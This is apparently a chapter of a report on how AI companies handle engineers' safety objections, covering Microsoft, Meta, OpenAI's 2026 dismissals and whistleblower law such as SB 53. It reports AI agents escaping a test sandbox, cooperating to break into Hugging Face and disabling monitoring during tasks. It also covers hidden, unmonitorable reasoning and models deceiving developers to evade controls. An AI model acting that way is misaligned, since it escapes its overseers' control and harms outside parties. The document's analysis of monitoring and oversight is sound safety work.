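Jones's independence from the Copilot Designer team helped him. He did not need its permission to test the product, and delaying the product would not have held up a launch by his own team. He could write to colleagues across the company and choose prompts that the official tests might have missed. His seniority may have helped him get a meeting with the managers responsible for the product, though the letters do not show this.

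In his letter to the board, Jones described the Office of Responsible AI's reporting channel as an email address that forwarded messages to five people, with no tracking number or deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not pass on reports about the team's products. A report could therefore reach the office without reaching anyone who could fix the fault. Jones wanted something closer to Microsoft's system for cybersecurity threats, with a record of each report from arrival to resolution.

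Jones also had no agreed limit on how often the product could fail, and no data to argue about what the limit should be. He gave the board more than 200 troubling images, which showed that the faults existed but not how common they were. If he had collected 200 in 1,000 attempts, the failure rate would have been one in five, but in 100,000 attempts it would have been one in 500. Microsoft could have measured the rate on ordinary prompts and decided what was acceptable for an app rated suitable for everyone. An official reviewer could have asked for that work before launch, but Jones could only ask for it after release.

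Going outside the company gave him more influence but put him at risk. He told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if necessary, although whistleblower laws do not cover every safety concern.

### Meta: the questionnaire and the instant decision

At Meta, specialists once had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before billions of users received them. They considered whether a change might violate privacy, harm minors or spread false information. An agreement with the FTC had required the company to review products for privacy since 2012, according to current and former employees.

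In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported on internal Meta documents it had obtained, which described a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). Meta was already rolling out the new process across the company that spring.

Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system then gives an "instant decision", which identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met those requirements and launches. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or those on which the team wants more feedback, but manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to have one.

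This means that engineers who want to release a product now make several judgements that reviewers used to make. They describe the project, decide whether its risks are new and check their own compliance. A hypothetical example shows why the description matters. Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests new friends by combining two kinds of information Meta already holds. If the questionnaire asks only whether the feature collects new data, the team can truthfully answer no. A human reviewer might ask whether the suggestions could reveal that two people attend the same clinic. An AI system could also raise that question, but only if the team's answers or other information available to the system point to it.

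Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not evaluate them mainly on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", though he thought automation could improve some reviews. EPIC, a US privacy group, argues more broadly that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact.

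Meta says it is automating only "low-risk decisions" and still uses human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, said the aim was to simplify decisions. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, said that companies need to use more AI if they want to work quickly and well, but that people need to check the systems.

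Meta's case is plausible for routine changes. If a company with 1,000 projects to review automated 900 of the reviews and had people audit 100 of those, its reviewers would examine 200 projects instead of 1,000. The same number of reviewers could then give each project five times as much attention, though Meta might use the savings to employ fewer reviewers.

Suppose that 18 of the 900 automated projects have a serious risk that the questionnaire missed. A random audit of 100 would include two of them on average, and the other 16 would launch without any human review. Even those two might launch before auditors review them, because the NPR article does not specify whether the audit comes before or after launch. A better system would choose projects for audit according to their possible harm and would not let the product team decide which risks are new.

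The documents also give some reason to doubt the "low-risk" description, because Meta was considering automated reviews in areas that included AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Some projects in these areas may carry little risk, but identifying them correctly was part of the human reviewers' job. For products and user data in the European Union, decisions and oversight were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

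Under the new process, a team can ask for a manual review, which might help an engineer who has doubts about a project. But asking slows down colleagues whom the company judges partly on speed. Under the old system, the review happened without anyone on the team having to request it. One current employee involved in the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible" and said that reviewers "provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong".

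### Who decides on frontier models

All three companies have separate policies for severe risks from their most capable models. They revise these policies from time to time, so a model released in late 2026 may have gone through a different process from the one described in the 2025 versions.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the 2025 text, a model that reached one of these levels could go to general release only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. The framework named several internal councils that might oversee the company's response but did not give the decision to a single council or executive. An engineer could therefore struggle to tell whom to persuade.

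Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 was clearer about the decision. The executives responsible for AI governance, or people they chose, received the test results and a recommendation and decided whether to approve deployment. The recommendation had to include an argument that safeguards had reduced the risk to medium or lower and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Employees could also anonymously report concerns about the framework or AI governance in general, and Microsoft promised to protect them from retaliation. An engineer in Jones's position could use that channel, though it would help him much more if Microsoft also tracked reports and had to answer them.

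Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also published in February 2025, gave the decision to a leadership team, which could request more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, Meta would not release the model until the company had reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop developing it.

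These policies set a high threshold for what counts as dangerous. Bard's diving advice, Copilot Designer's sexualised images and most changes to Instagram would fall well below it. Engineers worried about such harms still have to rely on the ordinary product review.

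## OpenAI in 2026: unheeded warnings and three dismissals

Testing a model can do harm before anyone proposes releasing it. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the breach.

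The employees who sent the warnings are anonymous, and no report identifies any of them as one of the three researchers. Evidence about one dispute therefore does not settle the other, although critics often treat the two disputes as one.

### The emails and the answer

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman revealed the warnings in The New York Times in late September, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. According to the full article, which DT Next reprinted, the reporters saw emails in which the employees worried about poor monitoring during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

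In other messages, staff asked about weaknesses in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees said the company dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly. The article does not mention anyone asking to cancel or postpone a release. As far as anyone has reported, the two who wrote the emails wanted the company to monitor its tests more closely.

The emails are the best-supported part of this account because the reporters read them. The claims about what OpenAI did afterwards rely on what employees said. The article does not name the executives who replied. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This suggests that Brockman and Stuckey were responsible for security, but it does not show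 that either man answered the emails.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times, which is suing the company over copyright, that OpenAI took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said the company had slowed some development to make its testing more secure. The article does not quote him disputing that the emails existed or explaining the reply.

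In the executives' defense, employees of a large company send many warnings, and reporters mostly hear about the ones that come true. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped their tests, so containing a capable model is evidently hard even for companies that have not faced the same accusations. The executives' reported reply is harder to defend, because it was about the schedule when they could have argued that the monitoring was good enough.

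People outside OpenAI describe similar treatment. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. OpenAI left another group's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT untouched until one of the group's researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. These cases concern ordinary software flaws, not the monitoring of models, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI received bad news than of how it ran its tests.

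*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed the July events with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than thirty hours ahead. This supports the two employees and suggests that better monitoring might have made a difference. However, the engineers who built the new monitors knew what had happened in July, so monitors built beforehand might have done worse.

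### Why a test can be dangerous

Elicitation, such as removing a model's refusals, giving it tools and letting it try many times, makes a test more informative but also makes the model more dangerous while the test is running. The model could harm people, including some who have never used the company's products, and a release review cannot protect them because it comes after the test.

Their protection depends mainly on the sandbox and on monitoring, which lets someone stop a run if the sandbox fails. Suppose that each run of a test has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in an escape, and that the company does 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is

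1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

If monitoring stops nine out of ten escapes before they do damage, the chance of at least one harmful escape in 10,000 runs falls to 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%. Real runs are less independent than this calculation assumes. Agents in the same sandbox face the same flaws and may cooperate, as they did in July, so one gap can let many out together.

The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks.

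Engineers could make tests safer by removing the model's tools or leaving its refusals in place, but they would then learn less about what an attacker could achieve. Better monitoring takes time and staff but does not limit the test in this way. An engineer who asks for it is raising a safety objection as serious as one to a launch, and someone with the authority to stop a test needs to hear it. OpenAI has since given some of its teams that authority.

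### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it had developed and tested its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". According to the state, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards that its public models have when it runs experiments, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

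The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing but refused to give details. Those details matter because a loss of control could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an agent attacking another company.

No court has tested these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes Pusateri's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments.

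The escapes at other companies are good evidence that OpenAI was not uniquely careless. They do less to rebut the charge that OpenAI could have foreseen this escape, because that depends on what people inside the company knew, and the two employees' emails are directly relevant to that. The suit also seeks an injunction, so a court could order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests.

### The researchers and their work

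The three researchers OpenAI dismissed worked on making its models safe and keeping them aligned with people's intentions. Much of the dispute concerns whether people will still be able to monitor a model's chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's researchers used to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. A model could do more of its reasoning as internal numbers that are never turned into words, which might improve its performance but would leave people less reasoning to check.

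The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper on the value of monitoring chain of thought. Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI and its competitors were co-authors.

In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak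 to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the logs, and Korbak says they communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

Wang had argued that AI development was moving too fast. According to the three researchers, she coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown that lets safety research catch up, and company leaders later adopted the term.

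### The investigation and the reasons given

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

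About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings that began at the same time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any such leak to The Information.

By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the dismissal. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes Balesni as saying the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

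Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given it to her for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not remove it. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she says she told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang is supposed to have done wrong.

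OpenAI has broadened its public explanation for the dismissals without making it much more specific. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, the company did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had violated.

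An employer may have good reasons to say little, such as the privacy of former staff or the possibility of a lawsuit. But outsiders then cannot check the accusation, and the researchers say they cannot answer it.

### The open letter

On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises its three requests. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop it. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and to maintain an open dialogue between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere.

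In their letter, the researchers wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and that board members and senior executives knew this. They also warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure of the rules. They did not ask for their jobs back, at least among the requests the press reported.

OpenAI replied the next day, in a statement reproduced by Financial Express, that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and stood by its decision. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it encouraged internal debate about safety. It agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping models monitorable, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

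The two sides therefore agreed on most of the policy. This is weak evidence against the theory that OpenAI punished the researchers for their opinions, since a company can publicly support a goal and still resent employees who press for it.

### What evaluators need and what companies hide

Outside evaluators can assess only what a company lets them see. For the Hugging Face inquiry, three researchers had a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. These limits make Korbak's complaint about access look reasonable.

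On the other side, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. A new model design can be very valuable, and the company cannot make it secret again once a competitor has learned it.

Keeping a design secret may even help safety. Pachocki worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people cannot monitor, and a leaked description of such a model could prompt competitors to copy it. But companies can also use secrecy to hide failures. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and disclosed the incident only after independent researchers revealed it. She adds that there is no clear sign that anything the three allegedly shared concerned such incidents.

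The conflict is sharpest over the subject Balesni worked on. To judge whether a model's reasoning will remain readable, an evaluator needs to know how the model reasons, which is part of what the company keeps secret. Even a researcher who removes the technical details from a document and shares it in good faith could reveal something the company wanted to protect. For example, if an OpenAI employee suddenly starts circulating a proposal against hidden reasoning, a well-informed reader may guess that OpenAI is considering hidden reasoning.

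Anthropic's agreement with METR deals with this by setting a default that Anthropic employees should share information with METR's embedded staff, except in certain categories, including model architectures. Under that rule, Balesni still could not have discussed an unreleased design, but he would have known that in advance. An engineer who has to guess the limit will either share too little to be useful or risk being dismissed.

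There is also a case for letting the company decide what its employees may share with outsiders, even when their motives are good. If every researcher could decide alone which secrets an outside group needed, the company could not keep any. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thinks there probably should not be one. He had no firm view on the dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared.

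### Retaliation, enforcement or a bad investigation

The public evidence fits several explanations. The researchers may have broken a serious rule. OpenAI may have used a rule as a pretext, or it may have punished a minor breach harshly because it considered these employees troublesome. Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation, a badly run investigation combined with "paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer.

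The written rules would be the most useful evidence. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was working out its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's case against Korbak would be much stronger if a policy from before August told staff not to discuss company work on Signal and he had read it, and much weaker if he was METR's official contact and nobody had told him which channels to use. For Balesni, the important documents are the authorisation to speak to Greenblatt and the version of the proposal he sent.

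It also matters how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. Disappearing messages look suspicious, but Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Suppose that investigators begin by thinking there is a 10% chance that someone leaked, and that 80% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent colleagues use them too, finding them raises the chance only to

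(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%.

If only 10% of innocent colleagues use disappearing messages, the chance rises to about 47%. Investigators could therefore learn very little from the phones unless they knew how common the practice was. Disappearing messages also destroy the record that might have cleared the researchers, so a company has good reason to ban them in official work and provide a logged channel.

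OpenAI questioned other employees during the inquiry. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the company would need to explain why it treated them differently. It might have a reason, such as a difference in what the messages contained. The most informative comparison would be with someone who had mishandled similar information but had never complained about safety.

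In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. This earlier case is only partly comparable, but it suggests that OpenAI has punished outside sharing before, which supports its claim to be enforcing a rule.

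But Aschenbrenner had also complained about the company's security. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's account that he received a formal warning for sending the board a security memo, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why it had dismissed him over the document instead of warning him. If this is accurate, a real or alleged breach of confidentiality and an unwelcome complaint both contributed to the decision. The account is Aschenbrenner's own, though Mowshowitz had seen no denial of it.

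Constantin reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on October 29 to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by November 13 and a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss staff who share safety information. None of the three researchers appears to have sued by December, so no court has ordered OpenAI to produce its records about the dismissals.

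### The assessors arrive

OpenAI kept working with outside evaluators, though the researchers had feared it might stop. It announced its agreements with the four assessors on November 16, the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire is studying models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

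The fourth, Transluce, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on site for six weeks. For the first time in this programme, the engineers who wrote those tests will have an outside reviewer, who can publish an opinion on what the tests miss.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, though thezvi reports that METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

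OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conversations with employees and for resolving disputes. These provide at least some of the clear rules Korbak had wanted, and should make it safer for an engineer to talk to an assessor through the approved route.

They also let the company control much of that route. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will select the employees whom Apollo may interview. Wang has said she worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An engineer who is willing to talk may not be on the list. Anyone who contacts Apollo privately could face the same complaint that Korbak says OpenAI made about him, that he had dealt with a third party outside approved channels.

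## Whistleblower law and employment contracts

Most employees of American AI companies work "at will", so the company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some reasons, but each law protects only certain people who report certain problems to the right recipient. An engineer who leaves over a safety dispute may also have signed a contract promising not to talk about it.

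### Equity in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Vox revealed the terms that month (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars.

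Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. Altman responded to the Vox article in a statement, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He added that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents with his signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely.

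The clause could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it, because anyone who stayed silent would never learn whether the threat was real. On May 23 the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI was releasing a majority of them from the promise not to criticise it.

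In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any reward for doing so. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

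That rule and the finance law behind it, the Dodd-Frank Act, could help an engineer whose company misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who only thinks the model is dangerous. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees of AI companies can use the Dodd-Frank Act when, for example, an SEC-registered company breaks securities law in marketing its technology. They must also report to the SEC, because the Supreme Court has ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation does not cover people who report only to their employer.

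### A policy in place of the old terms

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October, followed by a much longer version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company escalate a good-faith worry that a model could harm people, even if nobody has broken a law. The policy's examples include weak safeguards and gaps in red-teaming or launch procedures, so it would cover testers' doubts about GPT-4o's flattery.

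OpenAI's compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and can pass them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It aims to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but does not formally investigate whether they decided well. An engineer who complains that an executive overruled her may therefore learn only that the executive was entitled to do so and had read her evidence.

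The policy also lets staff report to government bodies without telling OpenAI first. Outside evaluators such as METR are not government bodies, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as possible misconduct. This text predates the events that led OpenAI to dismiss three researchers in October 2026, which gives the company some support in its dispute with them. But the policy does not mention Signal or establish which channels OpenAI had approved for the Hugging Face inquiry.

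### What California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the main American law written for these cases. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

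The strongest protection goes to a covered employee. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
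- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

It is unclear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover, and a court may have to decide. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading might include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks.

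A covered employee may report that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities, even if legal, pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. In both cases she needs reasonable cause for her belief, but she does not have to be right. The law covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists.

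The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is already public in a similar form do not count.

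LawAI criticises several parts of this definition. It excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however much damage the attack does, unless it meets one of the other conditions. It also excludes hundreds of deaths that happen in separate incidents. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves would probably not qualify, because each conversation would be a separate incident and the harm fits none of the three categories. The threshold of fifty people is also hard for an engineer to apply when deciding whether to speak up, because she may have good evidence that a safeguard fails but be unable to estimate how many people the failure would hurt.

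### Proof, remedies and the anonymous channel

If a company punishes a covered employee, she can sue. She must show that her report was probably a contributing factor, though not necessarily the only or main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than hers, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had never spoken. For instance, if a manager says he dismissed her for missing deadlines, it would help her case if colleagues had missed as many and kept their jobs.

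She can also ask for a court order before the case is over. The judge must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether denying it would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could matter more than money to an engineer who wants to return to work on a model before its release.

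If an engineer wins a retaliation suit, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees, and according to LawAI, existing California labour law would also entitle her to damages. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion, and whose name then leaks, may therefore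 have no claim under SB 53.

### Three people report a skipped test

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to test every new model for the ability to attack computer systems on its own. As a launch date approaches, managers skip the test. The company releases the model and states that it followed its framework. Three people find out and tell the attorney general: an evaluation engineer at the company, a product engineer on another team, and a contractor who works for an outside evaluator. The company learns their names and stops working with all of them.

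The evaluation engineer is in the best position. Assessing these risks is her job, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so skipping the test was a violation, and the false statement is probably another. She does not need evidence that the model is dangerous, which would have come from the skipped test.

The product engineer is probably not a covered employee, but section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code may protect him. It protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. SB 53 leaves those rights intact, so he can report the broken framework too. Section 1102.5 would not protect him if he reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law.

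Contractors have little whistleblower protection. Section 1102.5 covers only employees, and late changes to SB 53 removed contractors from that bill's protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. The changes came out of talks that involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, told the newspaper he could not recall many of the details.

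LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that he is really its employee. The argument would be hard to make against a developer that has no contract with him. If the evaluator had hired him as an employee, section 1102.5 might stop the evaluator from punishing him, but the developer could still deny him access to its models. OpenAI's policy might cover him as someone who provides services to the company, although he could have trouble enforcing it.

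The position changes if the framework never promised the test.

| Who reports | The framework promised the test | The framework did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | SB 53 protects her | SB 53 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Product engineer | Section 1102.5 protects him | Probably no protection |
| Contractor at an outside evaluator | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |

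### Risky but lawful

Much of what engineers object to resembles the entries in the right-hand column. No general law sets how long a company must test a model or forbids it from releasing one its testers distrust. In a June 2024 open letter quoted by LawAI, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

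SB 53 closes part of this gap by making large developers keep commitments that used to be voluntary, but the companies write those commitments themselves. Staff have very little to report if a framework promises only "appropriate" testing instead of naming each test and its pass mark, so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

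The protection for reporting catastrophic danger should cover risks that the frameworks leave out, but the harm threshold limits its reach. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who warned a government body about OpenAI's test environment before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and conclude that the employee's protection would have been unclear. Under SB 53, the difficulty would be the scale of the harm. A break-in at one software platform may injure nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so an engineer who foresaw exactly what happened might not have foreseen a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

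Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if the launch was legal and threatened no catastrophe, SB 53 would not have protected her objection, even if OpenAI dismissed her because of it.

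### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, New York's law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when only one person is at risk. Illinois has protected good-faith reports of such dangers under its general whistleblower law since January 2025. An engineer in either state might therefore be protected when reporting a release that is lawful but dangerous.

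New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will add to the violations staff can report by requiring large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, has already invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure website.

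U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their job, if they report a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employees could not waive their rights by contract.

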